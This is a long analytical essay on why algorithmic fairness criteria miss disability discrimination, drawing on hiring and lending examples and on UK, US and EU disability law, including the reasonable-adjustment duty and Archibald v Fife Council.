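The labels a classifier learns from also reflect the conditions under which they were recorded, even after those conditions change. Imagine a sales team that worked entirely by telephone and gave poor ratings to staff who stammered. Those ratings depended on the person, the job and the use of telephones, but the employer's files record them as facts about the staff. If the team later moves to online chat, a hiring tool fitted to the old ratings will still mark down applicants who resemble the staff who struggled on the telephone.

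Binns and Kirkham point out that in hiring, the list of "successful" past candidates may reflect exclusionary recruitment or workplaces. Leaving disability out of the data does not solve this, because other recorded facts can act as proxies for it. Recording the setting would help in principle, but the setting that produced a year's performance rating includes a manager's patience and colleagues' habits in meetings, which employers do not usually write down. People the employer turned away have no rating.

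### When the system is the barrier

A system that describes the environment, well or badly, also becomes part of that environment, e, once an organisation starts to use it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues make this point about any technology used in decisions about disability, whether or not its designers had disability in mind. The records that trained the system predate its use, so they describe a slightly different environment from the one in which it will operate.

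Lending is the clearest case. Binns and Kirkham's example of a borrower with dyslexia who loses points for capitalisation is based on *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), a study of an online furniture shop in Germany. The shop sent out goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each sale was in effect a small loan. The study covered 270,399 purchases between October 2015 and December 2016. The researchers counted a customer as having defaulted if the shop sent three reminders without result and passed the claim to a debt collector, which happened in about 1% of cases.

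Berg and colleagues found that customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used initial capitals. Roughly 1% of customers mistyped their email address, and 5.09% of them defaulted. The researchers combined these with other traces that customers leave when they use a website, such as the type of device and the time of day. Given one customer who paid and one who defaulted, a model using only these traces would rank the defaulter as riskier 69.6% of the time, slightly better than the 68.3% for a credit bureau's score. Lenders therefore have a commercial reason to use these traces, and Berg and colleagues note that one German lender, Kreditech, was already taking missing capitals into account.

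The traces do not record whether a customer has dyslexia, so the study does not show whether the pattern holds for dyslexic customers. Typing one's own name in lower case may also have more to do with haste than spelling.

The shop did not let customers pay later if their predicted chance of default was above 10%. As a rough calculation, suppose a customer has a 1% chance of default, typing in lower case doubles the prediction, and mistyping an email address multiplies it by about five. Lower case alone would raise the prediction to 2%, which would not change the decision, but both together would raise it to about 10%, where the shop begins to refuse. A customer whose dyslexia affects both could then lose the chance to pay later, even if their true risk was still 1%.

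In the notation, x is dyslexia, t is filling in a form, and e includes the scoring rule. Before lenders scored capital letters, a lower-case name on an order form had no effect on anyone's credit. The rule created the disadvantage by using a correlation that was accurate for customers in general. Berg and colleagues expect people to adapt once they know that lenders look at such things. But they also list typing mistakes among the traces that a customer could avoid only by changing "intrinsic habits", which someone with dyslexia may not be able to do.

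The lender could repair this in two ways. It could ask customers whether they have dyslexia, which many may prefer not to disclose, and hope for enough cases to learn a separate pattern for those who do. Or it could have the form capitalise names automatically and stop scoring capitals. It would then lose a little predictive power but remove the barrier without needing to know who has dyslexia.

### The abstraction error

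These failures all stem from how computer scientists learn to build things. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) begins with abstraction, the practice of describing a system only by its inputs, outputs and the relation between them. Abstraction lets a programmer use the same method to predict loan defaults, reoffending and poor job performance. The paper argues that researchers who try to make machine learning fair have kept this habit, and so have left out the social context that determines whether a result is fair. It calls this an abstraction error because fairness is a property of whole systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of the software inside them.

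Their main example is bail. A risk tool might come with a guarantee that, if courts use certain thresholds, the difference in treatment between racial groups will stay below some percentage. But judges see the score as a recommendation, and they may ignore it or follow it more readily for some defendants than for others. The guarantee then fails even though the software has done what its designers promised.

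Selbst and colleagues name five such traps, and two of them closely match the stammer example. Designers fall into the "portability trap" when they move a tool to a setting it was not built for. The software company does this when it sells a product developed on mixed records to a firm that uses only video. Designers fall into the "ripple effect trap" when they fail to see that a new tool, such as the lender's rule, changes the system around it.

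Technical methods exist for moving a classifier between settings, but Selbst and colleagues argue that these treat context only as a shift in the statistical distribution of features and labels, which is not expressive enough. They are right, though sometimes a change of context is only a change in proportions. If the software company has recorded the interview format, it can adapt its product to the video-only firm by giving all the weight to the video records, which reduces the error from 80% to 20%. The method fails when the old data does not include the new setting, as is always the case with an untried adjustment.

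The paper makes a conceptual argument about how the mistakes can happen and does not measure how often they do. It accepts that designers cannot include everything, since a model of the whole of society would lose the benefits of abstraction. It suggests drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one. For the interview software, that could mean evaluating the classifier together with the interview format and the recruiter who can change it. Where a system depends on attributes that nobody can measure, the paper recommends strongly resisting the introduction of any new technology.

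### Don't race and sex depend on context too?

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that disability is special. Racial categories differ between countries and centuries, and many philosophers think race and gender are products of how societies treat bodies. One definition of disability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from Howard and Aas, builds on Sally Haslanger's account of race and gender. The disadvantages tied to race and gender also vary with the setting. An employer that hides applicants' names may reduce racial discrimination at that stage of hiring, so racial disadvantage could also be written as a function of x, e and t.

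Much of this is correct. Binns and Kirkham themselves say that the assumption of neat categories is wrong for every protected characteristic, and only "especially so" for disability. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin (2018) makes the stronger claim that fairness for disabled people differs from fairness for other protected groups. Some of the grounds for that claim are stronger than others.

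One difference between disability and race is that membership of the group is less stable for disability. A person's recorded race rarely changes between a video interview and a written one, so an analyst can hold the group fixed and see how its disadvantage varies. On the interactional definition, the same person may be disabled in the first interview and not in the second. Bennett and Keyes argue in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* that disabilities appear, or fail to appear, in so many ways that they cause problems for any method that depends on categories. The analyst can partly avoid this problem by grouping people by impairment instead. Disability then looks more like race, though the groups are far more numerous and varied. The difference is one of degree, and some of it comes from the choice of definition.

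Impairments are also more often connected with the task itself. A stammer changes the recording that the software analyses, so hiding the word "stammer" from the employer doesn't remove the pauses. The Stanford entry calls this the human variation model, on which many disadvantages come from a mismatch between people and their surroundings, whether or not anyone intends exclusion. Other groups face mismatches too, such as when speech recognition works poorly for a regional accent or safety equipment comes only in men's sizes. But mismatch is a very common form of disadvantage for disabled people, and it differs for each impairment.

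The argument that disability is just another input is weakest when it comes to remedies. If an employer rejects a Black applicant because of race, the benchmark is how it would have treated the same person if they were white. That is hard to prove, but the employer's records at least include white applicants assessed under the same procedure. For the applicant with a stammer, the problem is the timed video interview itself, and equal treatment means giving everyone that same interview. The records may include nobody who was assessed in any other way. To decide fairly, the employer needs to know how the applicant would do in a different kind of interview, which it has not yet held.

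## What judgements does disability law require?

An employer may sometimes have to offer a different kind of interview before it has data on how that kind works. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires employers to take reasonable steps to remove a disabled applicant's disadvantage. If the applicant complains, an employment tribunal decides whether the employer did so. The tribunal first has to establish whether the applicant is disabled, using a definition that hardly mentions the person's setting. It then has to consider what happened to the applicant in one setting and what would have happened in another.

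### Who counts as disabled

Under section 6 of the Equality Act 2010, a person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment that has "a substantial and long-term adverse effect" on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. *The Equality Act 2010*, a guide by the charity Enhance the UK, explains that "substantial" only means more than minor or trivial. "Long-term" means the effect has lasted, or is likely to last, at least 12 months.

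The Act's definition of disability covers about 18% of the working-age population, according to Binns and Kirkham. Courts and tribunals have accepted impairments including dyslexia, depression, a peanut allergy and a severe case of eczema. The Act also protects people who had a disability in the past, so a record of someone's present health may not show whether they are protected.

Critics call the definition medical because it starts with an impairment and treats the person's difficulties as effects of it. It leaves out barriers such as steps, telephones and scoring rules. In some cases a doctor's certificate is enough to establish disability. Under regulations from 2010, anyone certified as blind or partially sighted by a consultant ophthalmologist counts as disabled, whatever their surroundings. Binns and Kirkham note that the UN convention puts less emphasis on the medical model.

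A diagnosis does not usually settle the matter, though. The word "dyslexia" in a file doesn't show whether the effect on this person is more than trivial. Someone has to find out how they manage with ordinary reading and writing, and what counts as ordinary changes over time. In 1990, for example, few people needed to fill in online forms. Section 6 is close to D(x) in the notation of the previous section, with everyday life in present-day Britain as a fixed background.

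The applicant with a stammer would therefore have to describe its effect on activities such as telephone calls and conversations with strangers. The score of 56 in the video interview would be weak evidence of this effect, because the software might have marked down anyone who paused. The interview becomes central only once the applicant has met the definition of disability and asks what the employer should have done.

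### Reasonable adjustments, step by step

Section 20 of the Act applies to three kinds of barrier. The first is a "provision, criterion or practice", a broad term that covers written rules, tests and informal habits. The others are physical features, such as steps, and the lack of an auxiliary aid, such as screen-reading software. If one of these puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with non-disabled people, the organisation must take reasonable steps to avoid the disadvantage or provide the aid.

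The tribunal starts with the disadvantage. For the applicant with a stammer, the practice is the timed video interview that penalises pauses, and the disadvantage is the 12 points the applicant loses. The employer's records do not show that loss.

The next judgement is which steps are possible. The Disability Discrimination Act 1995, which the 2010 Act replaced, listed twelve examples. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reproduced them in *Archibald v Fife Council* (2004). They include changing someone's hours, giving some of their duties to a colleague, providing a reader or interpreter, and "modifying procedures for testing or assessment". In the stammer case, the employer could allow written answers, arrange an untimed conversation or stop scoring pauses. Binns and Kirkham stress that finding a solution is the organisation's responsibility, not the disabled person's.

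The tribunal then decides which steps are reasonable. Under the 1995 Act, it had to consider how far a step would prevent the disadvantage, how practicable it was, its cost, the disruption it would cause, the employer's resources, and whether outside help was available. Brightmine's *Reasonable adjustments for disabilities* lists almost the same factors from the official employment code under the 2010 Act. The code also includes the type and size of the employer. A national retailer might have to pay its supplier to change the interview software, while a café with six staff could interview the applicant in person. The 2010 Act generally forbids employers from charging the applicant for an adjustment.

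What counts as reasonable also depends on what other people are doing. Williams (2024), in *Ability Capitalism*, argues that employers and judges decide it by weighing costs against benefits, and that the costs depend on what is normal at work. Before 2020, employers had refused many disabled employees' requests to work from home. When the first lockdown began that March, employers arranged it for everyone who could do their job remotely, using technology that had existed for years. Williams and a colleague later interviewed 41 disabled workers, one of whom said that "as soon as the pandemic hit, it became possible".

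Forty-one interviews cannot show how many employers changed their minds about working from home. But a classifier trained on employers' decisions from before 2020 would probably still classify requests to work from home as unreasonable.

The duty to make adjustments is about results. In *Archibald*, Lord Hope wrote that making adjustments "is not an end in itself", and that the end is reached when the person is no longer at a substantial disadvantage. Binns and Kirkham add that an employer may choose between effective steps and can comply by accident. A personnel record marked "adjustment made: yes" is therefore poor evidence of compliance, and an empty field does not prove a breach.

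### The road sweeper who could no longer walk

Mrs Archibald began work as a road sweeper for Fife Council in Scotland in May 1997. In April 1999 a rare complication of minor surgery left her virtually unable to walk. She could still do desk work, and the council sent her on computer and administration courses, where her assessment was very positive. She then applied for more than 100 council posts. All were on a slightly higher pay scale than hers, and council policy required anyone moving up a grade to interview competitively. She didn't get any of the jobs. She thought the interviewers could not see past her job as a road sweeper. In March 2001 the council dismissed her.

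She lost in three courts, each for a different reason. The employment tribunal held that excusing her from the interviews would be preferential treatment, which it thought the 1995 Act did not require. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the interview policy had not disadvantaged her because it applied to everyone. The Court of Session held that the duty to make adjustments did not arise, since no adjustment would have enabled her to sweep roads.

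An analyst might have reached the last two conclusions from the council's files. The council applied the same interview rule to every employee seeking a higher grade, and every road sweeper had to walk. An analyst comparing Mrs Archibald with other road sweepers, or with other candidates for office jobs, would have found no difference in how the council treated them.

The House of Lords allowed her appeal. In the leading speech, Lady Hale reasoned that an employer's "arrangements" include how it divides work into jobs and the rule that anyone who cannot do their job is liable to dismissal. Those arrangements put Mrs Archibald at a substantial disadvantage. The 1995 Act's list of steps also included a transfer to an existing vacancy, which would make little sense if the duty ended whenever someone could no longer do their present job. The council might therefore have had to move her to a desk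 job without an interview.

The judges did not fully agree about whom to compare Mrs Archibald with. According to Lord Rodger, Lady Hale had in mind non-disabled people generally, but he thought the comparison should be with a narrower group, the other employees who could do their own jobs and so were not at risk of dismissal. He thought this group would change with the situation. In a dispute about promotion it would be the people competing for the post, and in a dispute about flexible working it might be everyone else in the office. The choice made no difference to her appeal, but someone writing software to measure disadvantage would have to make it before calculating anything.

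The House of Lords sent the case back to the tribunal to establish the circumstances and decide what had been reasonable. It did not decide that the council should have given her a desk job.

### When equal treatment is not enough

Lady Hale contrasted disability with sex and race. Men and women, she wrote, are "opposite sides of the same coin" in discrimination law, so treating men more favourably discriminates against women, and vice versa. The 1995 Act, by contrast, "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment" for disabled people. The council had already shortlisted Mrs Archibald for every post she applied for. Lord Hope called this positive discrimination and held that it was within the council's duty.

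The 2010 Act keeps this asymmetry. Under section 13, a non-disabled person cannot claim direct discrimination just because an employer treated a disabled person better. The employer can therefore give the applicant with a stammer an extra half hour without facing such a claim from the other applicants, but it may break the law if it gives everyone the same interview and the same threshold. Binns and Kirkham conclude from differences like this that AI fairness needs a separate approach for disability.

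An employer has to provide more favourable treatment only where the step is reasonable, and only for people who meet the section 6 definition of disability. Lady Hale observed that it is lawful to discriminate against someone who wears spectacles but not against someone with a visual impairment. An employer therefore still has to classify people as disabled or not, even though the classification doesn't determine what it should do for them.

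In some places, the duty to make adjustments is not limited to disability. Blackham, in *Extending reasonable adjustments* (2026), reports that the Australian state of Victoria has long required adjustments for parents and carers, and that two Australian territories have extended the duty to every protected characteristic. This supports the sceptical view that disability is not special, since legislators can require the same kind of judgement for other groups.

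### Waiting for a request or planning ahead

A British employer's duty is reactive. According to Binns and Kirkham, it concerns particular individuals, and the employer is liable only if it knew or should have known of the disability. Blackham finds the same pattern in Australia and points out that a reactive duty relies on people to know what adjustment they need, disclose their disability and ask for a change. The applicant with a stammer may not know that the software deducts points for pauses, and so may not know what to ask for.

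Under Schedule 2 to the Equality Act, shops, lenders, benefits agencies and other organisations that provide services or carry out public functions owe a wider duty to "disabled persons generally". The Act's explanatory notes call the duty anticipatory because organisations must anticipate disabled people's needs. A law article, *The anticipatory reasonable adjustment duty*, describes this as continually identifying any possible disadvantage related to disability. A lender that scores applicants on their use of capital letters should therefore consider borrowers with dyslexia before any of them applies. This duty is much closer to Oliver's use of the social model as a tool for finding barriers.

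There are exceptions. A service provider need not fundamentally alter its service, and a public body need not act beyond its powers. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose service is intrinsically based on AI probably does not have to offer an alternative that doesn't use AI.

Section 20 has another limit, which affects disability benefits and care charges. *McCue v Glasgow City Council* concerned a council's practice of deducting some, but not all, of a disabled man's disability-related expenses. The UK Supreme Court held that the practice did not put him at a disadvantage compared with non-disabled people because it applied only to disabled people, so the part of section 20 that deals with practices did not apply. A formula that an agency uses only for disabled claimants could fall outside the duty for the same reason, however badly it fits a particular claimant.

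The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, publishes guidance on these duties. Its updated code for services took effect on 5 August 2026 and creates no new legal obligations, according to Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force* (2026). The government's *Explanatory memorandum* says that the code replaces one from 2011 and that courts must take any relevant part of it into account.

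The EHRC's *Draft code of practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026) gives an example that would be hard to capture in a data field. A council's planning office is up a flight of stairs, with a bell at ground level for disabled visitors. Staff are slow to answer it, even in bad weather. A database might well record the entrance as accessible, but according to the draft, the bell is unlikely to be a reasonable solution. That judgement depends on how long people wait and on the inconvenience and loss of dignity involved.

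In another of the draft's examples, an estate agent holds detailed presentations in a room that some disabled people cannot reach, and sends them short brochures instead. The draft says this is unlikely to be good enough. A virtual meeting might be, but only if the agent had no reasonable way of giving them physical access, so whether it is lawful could depend on the building.

### Rejection because of the pauses

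Suppose the employer made no adjustment and rejected the applicant with a stammer. Under section 15 of the Act, an organisation discriminates if it treats a disabled person unfavourably "because of something arising in consequence of" their disability and cannot show that the treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Here, the "something" is the applicant's pauses. The applicant would not have to show that the employer treated a fluent speaker better, or that other people who stammer also did badly.

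Binns and Kirkham explain that the "something" need not be the main cause of the treatment, so long as its influence was more than trivial. In one of their examples, an employer dismissed a wheelchair user for racist remarks. He argued that he had been angry because of a failure to make reasonable adjustments, and he won an appeal. His personnel file might have listed misconduct as the reason for his dismissal, with nothing to connect it to his disability.

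An organisation has a defence under section 15 if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. This defence does not cover an organisation that knew about the disability but did not know that it caused the pauses. A lender that refuses a borrower over missing capitals might rely on this defence if nothing in the application suggested dyslexia.

The borrower could instead claim indirect discrimination under section 19, where ignorance is no defence. The borrower must show that the scoring rule puts both them and people who share their characteristic at a particular disadvantage. For disability, this means people with the same disability, so the comparison is between customers with and without dyslexia, not between disabled and non-disabled customers. Statistics can help prove the disadvantage, but Binns and Kirkham note that they are not essential,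 and that nobody has to explain why the rule has this effect. The lender can still defend the rule as proportionate.

Since January 2024, someone outside the protected group can also claim if the same rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. An applicant without a stammer who pauses because English is their second language might try to bring such a claim over the interview software. If it succeeded, a column recording who is disabled would omit some people who could claim disability discrimination.

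### The American and European tests

American law gives an individual a more direct way to challenge a test. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rule also covers classes of people, but the applicant with a stammer could rely on it without knowing how anyone else who stammers had scored. They would have to show that the stammer caused the low score, and the employer would then have to justify scoring fluency for that job. That might be possible for a radio presenter but hardly for a warehouse worker, even if the software was identical.

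The European Union's main directive on discrimination at work, from 2000, does not define disability. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice took its definition from the UN convention. Danish employers had dismissed two employees, one with back pain and one with whiplash, after long sick leave. The court held that an illness, curable or not, can amount to a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that, together with barriers, may hinder someone's participation in professional life. It also held that shorter working hours can be a reasonable adjustment.

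The setting is therefore part of the EU definition, whereas under the British Act it matters mainly after a person has met the definition. The court still required an impairment, so it adopted an interactional definition rather than the strong reading of the social model. A national court applying this definition needs to know about the person's work as well as their health.

### What the records contain

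Personnel databases usually hold job titles, pay, absences and the outcomes of decisions. Benefits databases hold claims, diagnoses, assessment scores and awards. Organisations differ in what else they keep, and data protection law restricts how much health information they can add. The table lists what a decision-maker would need to know to answer each legal question.

| Legal question | Facts needed | Normally in a personnel or benefits database? |
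|---|---|---|
| Is this person disabled under section 6? | The impairment, its effect on everyday activities and how long it will last | Partly. A diagnosis or assessment may be there, but personnel files rarely cover everyday life |
| Does a practice put this person at a substantial disadvantage? | How the person fares under the practice, and how suitable comparators fare | Partly. The result is there, but usually not its cause or the right comparators |
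| What steps would remove the disadvantage? | The alternatives, and how this person would fare under each | Rarely, unless someone has already tried them |
| Is a step reasonable? | Its likely effect, cost and disruption, and the organisation's resources | Not in the person's record. Accounts may give some of the costs |
| Did the organisation know of the disability, or should it have known? | What the person disclosed and what staff noticed | Partly. Forms may be there, but conversations usually are not |
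| What barriers should a service anticipate? | Inspections of the service and disabled people's experience of it | No |
| Did unfavourable treatment arise from the disability? | The real reasons for the decision and their connection with the disability | Partly. A stated reason is there, but rarely the connection |
| Does a rule disadvantage people with the same disability? | Outcomes for people with that disability, or other evidence of the rule's effect | Rarely, and often for too few people |
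| Does a test screen out this individual under US law? | Whether the disability lowered the result, and what the job requires | The result and a job description, but not the cause |
| Is the person disabled under *HK Danmark*? | The long-term limitation and the barriers in the person's working life | The illness may be there, but rarely the barriers |
| Can the organisation justify the treatment? | Its aim, the evidence that the treatment serves it, and the less harmful alternatives | No |

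## Why do fairness criteria miss these judgements?

A personnel database shows who applied for a job, whom the software selected and how well those hired did the job. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have devised ways to test systems for discrimination using records like these. Their main tool is the fairness criterion, a mathematical condition that a system must meet to count as fair, usually a comparison between groups. Fairness criteria can detect some kinds of disability discrimination. But most compare different people under an organisation's existing procedure, whereas a tribunal deciding on an adjustment has to compare one person's position under the existing procedure with their position under an adjusted one.

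### Four definitions of fairness

Let A be 1 if an applicant is disabled and 0 if not. Let Y be 1 if the applicant is qualified for the job, and let Ŷ be 1 if the software selects them. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) is the share of disabled applicants whom the software selects.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the software to select the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

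Under demographic parity, a system that selects 30% of non-disabled applicants has to select 30% of disabled ones. The criterion assumes that every applicant belongs to one of two groups and that the records show which, but the records can be wrong. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) quotes a person who had to name their disability on a form with no option for depression, anxiety or panic disorder. The person could continue only by falsely stating that they had no disability, so an analyst would count them in the wrong group. The group label, like the "disability" column discussed earlier, also leaves out the setting.

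Equalised odds compares qualified applicants with other qualified applicants, and unqualified ones with other unqualified ones:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalised odds allows selection rates to differ if one group contains more qualified people. However, it assumes that Y, the record of who is qualified, is accurate and unaffected by barriers. Employers cannot observe directly who is qualified, so they use a stand-in such as past performance ratings. Suppose the ratings come from the telephone sales team in the earlier example, which marked down staff who stammered. Those staff are recorded as Y = 0, so under equalised odds, software that rejects people like them makes no error.

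Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012, because a system can meet demographic parity by picking members of one group at random to make up the numbers. Under individual fairness, similar people must get similar results. If f(i) is applicant i's chance of selection and d(i, j) is a measure of how much applicants i and j differ in ways that matter for the job, then for every pair:

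|f(i) − f(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Someone has to choose d, and whether the criterion detects a disability barrier depends almost entirely on that choice. The applicant with a stammer scored 56, and a fluent speaker giving the same answers would have scored 68. If d compares interview scores, the two applicants are far apart, and the criterion allows the software to treat them differently. If d compares the content of their answers, they are identical, and selecting only the fluent speaker counts as unfair. The criterion therefore detects the barrier only if the person who chose d had already recognised the penalty for pauses as a barrier.

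Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with an imagined version of the same applicant whose disability status is different. The analyst needs a causal model, which describes how disability affects the other features, and uses it to work out how those features would change:

P(Ŷ = 1 with A set to 1 | x, a) = P(Ŷ = 1 with A set to 0 | x, a)

Here x and a are the applicant's actual features and status. This criterion does catch the problem in the stammer example, because the applicant fails with the stammer and would have passed without it. It also resembles the British rule against treating someone unfavourably because of something arising from their disability, although an employer can sometimes justify such treatment.

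Counterfactual fairness, though, imagines a change to the person. In the earlier notation, where disability is D(x, e, t), it changes x and leaves the environment e alone, whereas an adjustment changes e. Both comparisons might give 68 for the applicant with a stammer, but they could give very different results for someone deaf from birth. Had that person been able to hear, they might have had a different first language, schooling and career, and no analyst could say how they would have done in the interview, whereas it is much easier to find out whether an interpreter helps.

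### A shortlist of twenty

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, assessed three approaches to fairness. The paper follows the UN convention's account of disability. In its example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled. They all take an online test, and an AI system uses their results, CVs and letters to suggest 20 people for interview.

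The simplest approach is to keep disability out of the data, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Trewin imagines five applicants who use a screen reader or magnifier to take a test that is not fully accessible. They take longer to answer, so a system that treats speed as a sign of skill may reject all five without any record that they are disabled.

Under statistical parity, the shortlist should include one disabled applicant. Trewin points out that the employer may not know who is disabled, partly because American law forbids employers to ask applicants. An overall figure can also hide discrimination against a smaller group, such as the five who use assistive technology. Trewin considers testing every such group impractical, because there will rarely be enough people or enough detail about their disabilities.

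If the system chose 20 people at random, it would leave out every disabled applicant more than a third of the time, and all five users of assistive technology about nine times in ten. An auditor who saw that all five had missed the shortlist therefore could not tell whether the test was at fault.

Trewin also objects that statistical parity "cannot accommodate genuine differences between groups". This objection is hard to apply to disability because a difference can be genuine in one setting and disappear in another. The five applicants are slower on this test, but they might be as fast as anyone else on an accessible version. Whether their slowness should count depends on whether the job involves working quickly with inaccessible software.

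Trewin is more favourable to individual fairness. An auditor can check it without knowing who is disabled, by testing the system on invented applicants to see whether similar ones get similar results. Trewin suggests considering it wherever a system uses how long someone takes to complete a task, but warns that each use needs its own measure of similarity and that response time could bias that measure.

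Trewin's example measure, which compares relevant experience and test scores, can have the same problem. If the test is inaccessible, it may lower disabled applicants' scores as well as lengthen their times. Treating equal scores equally would then leave disabled applicants at a disadvantage in the shortlist. It would be better to start by checking the test with disabled users.

### Equal rates and ten rejections

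A larger invented example shows how a system can meet both group criteria and still exclude everyone with a particular impairment. An employer uses the video interview software on 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are disabled:

| | Disabled | Non-disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 |
| Qualified | 50 | 450 |
| Qualified and selected | 27 | 243 |
| Not qualified but selected | 3 | 27 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 30% |
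| Share of qualified applicants selected | 54% | 54% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 6% | 6% |

The software meets demographic parity because it selects 30% of each group. It meets equalised odds because it selects 54% of the qualified applicants and 6% of the unqualified ones in each group. Yet it rejects all ten of the disabled applicants who stammer, five of whom are qualified.

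The ten rejections don't show up in the totals because the other 90 disabled applicants do slightly better than non-disabled people, which offsets them. The software selects 30 of the 90 (33%), including 27 of the 45 who are qualified (60%). *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) discusses a similar problem called fairness gerrymandering, in which a system looks fair for race and for gender separately but is unfair to, for example, black women.

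Checking each impairment separately would reveal the disparity here, since the selection rate is 0% for people who stammer and 30% for everyone else. If each of the ten people who stammer had a 30% chance of selection, there would be only about a 3% chance that none was selected, so the employer would have good reason to investigate.

The method becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. An employer that treated everyone fairly and checked 50 groups of ten people should expect chance alone to leave one or two groups with no one selected. It would learn almost nothing from groups of two or three people. Binns adds that testing every possible subgroup can lead to overfitting, which means adjusting a system to chance patterns in past data.

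Audit rules may also leave small groups out. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but lets auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Angelina Wang (2025) notes in *Identities are not Interchangeable*. If a similar rule applied to impairments, an auditor could exclude the ten applicants who stammer in a pool of 1,000.

Even when a fairness check finds that none of the ten applicants who stammer were selected, it does not show that the pauses caused the rejections, or which change to the interview would help. One applicant might do well in writing, another might need an untimed conversation, and a third might be unqualified and would be rejected in any format. The employer could remove the gap by picking three of the ten at random. The selection rate for people who stammer would then be 30%, but the interview would be unchanged and the other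 seven would be no better off.

The duty to make adjustments also doesn't depend on a gap in selection rates. Suppose the software had originally selected three of the ten. A check of selection rates would have shown no problem, but a fourth applicant who lost 12 points because of pauses could still be entitled to a different interview.

An adjustment can even make the figures look worse. Suppose the employer lets the ten applicants answer in writing, three of the five qualified ones now pass, and the employer adds them to those already selected. It has now selected 33% of disabled applicants, compared with 30% of the others, and 60% of qualified disabled applicants, compared with 54% of the other qualified applicants. The results no longer meet either criterion, although the Equality Act allows this more favourable treatment and may require it.

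Software that had to equalise the rates could reject three qualified disabled applicants who don't stammer, or select 27 more qualified non-disabled applicants. Either would satisfy both criteria exactly without changing the interview format.

Many auditors would overlook a gap this small. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate causes concern if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the lower rate, 30%, is about 91% of the higher rate, 33%. If disabled applicants had started with the lower selection rate, the same adjustment would have brought the rates closer together. The adjustment's effect on parity depends on the selection rate of other applicants, so it is a poor guide to whether the adjustment was right.

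### What Binns and Kirkham argue

Binns and Kirkham criticise fairness methods for borrowing loosely from American discrimination law and treating race, gender, disability and other traits the same way. The formulas above are an example, since they would be identical if A stood for sex. Wang finds that technical papers commonly define A as "the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)" and do not later specify which attribute it is.

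Few fairness researchers have focused on disability. Lenders and Oloo (2024) reviewed 1,570 papers for *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and found only eight that focused on discrimination against disabled people. They classified the papers by title and abstract, so they may have missed some, but a more careful search would probably still find few.

Binns and Kirkham's objection to neat categories applies to most fairness methods, which need groups to be "neatly categorisable". They think the distinctive concepts in disability law make the problem worse.

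Binns and Kirkham also argue that fairness researchers look for discrimination in too few places. Researchers typically focus on decisions, such as who gets an interview, but equality law also covers the procedures around a decision. Binns and Kirkham give the example of confidentiality. Some disabled people worry about who will see information about their disability. If an organisation's system does nothing to address these worries, the organisation may be discriminating indirectly, unless it can justify the system.

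Selection rates would not reveal this kind of harm. Imagine that another ten people who stammer read that the job involves a timed video interview and decide not to apply. They are not among the 1,000 applicants, so every rate in the example stays the same.

The law may require an organisation to treat disabled people differently. Binns and Kirkham suggest that an employer that uses software to score applicants might have to discount the scores of those it has identified as having a speech impairment. Most fairness methods try to equalise results between groups under one procedure, but the duty to make adjustments may require a different procedure for one person.

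Binns and Kirkham argue from equality and data protection law, not from the social model. Their conclusion still bears on the social model, because a practice that puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage is a barrier in that model's sense, and the duty to make adjustments requires the organisation to deal with it. Applying that duty means comparing D(x, e, t) with D(x, e′, t), where e′ is the setting after the adjustment. Demographic parity, equalised odds and individual fairness compare different people in the same setting, and counterfactual fairness changes the person. None of them includes e′, so they leave out both the legal duty and the social model's claim that the setting disables people.

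This step connects the social model only to the part of the law about adjustments. The Act's definition of disability still starts from an impairment, and an employer may leave a barrier in place if removing it would cost too much. An employer could therefore obey the law and still, according to the social model, disable people.

The point about adjustments is the strongest part of the case. Better categories would weaken the objection about neat groups, and auditors could examine drop-out rates as well as decisions. But even with a perfect record of every applicant's impairment and every stage of recruitment, comparing groups under the present interview would not show how an individual applicant would do in a different interview.

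Binns and Kirkham accept that fairness methods "could have a meaningful role to play in mitigating harms" if there is enough data about disabled people, their privacy is safe, and organisations also take other measures. For example, the supplier of the interview software could compare how well the software performs for people with and without speech impairments. This comparison would uncover the ten rejections, and the supplier could then change the model.

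Lenders and Oloo describe a 2022 paper in which Maarten Buyl and colleagues suggest building adjustments into the software itself. Interview software could process sign language, and CV software could ignore career gaps for applicants with a history of illness. These adjustments would change the setting and help many people at once. But they depend on someone having foreseen the barrier, and the CV software would need each applicant's disability status as an input, which data protection law restricts.

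### Individual fairness and individual justice

Binns argues that replacing group comparisons with a criterion about individuals would not solve the problem, because individual fairness and what legal philosophers call individual justice are almost opposites.

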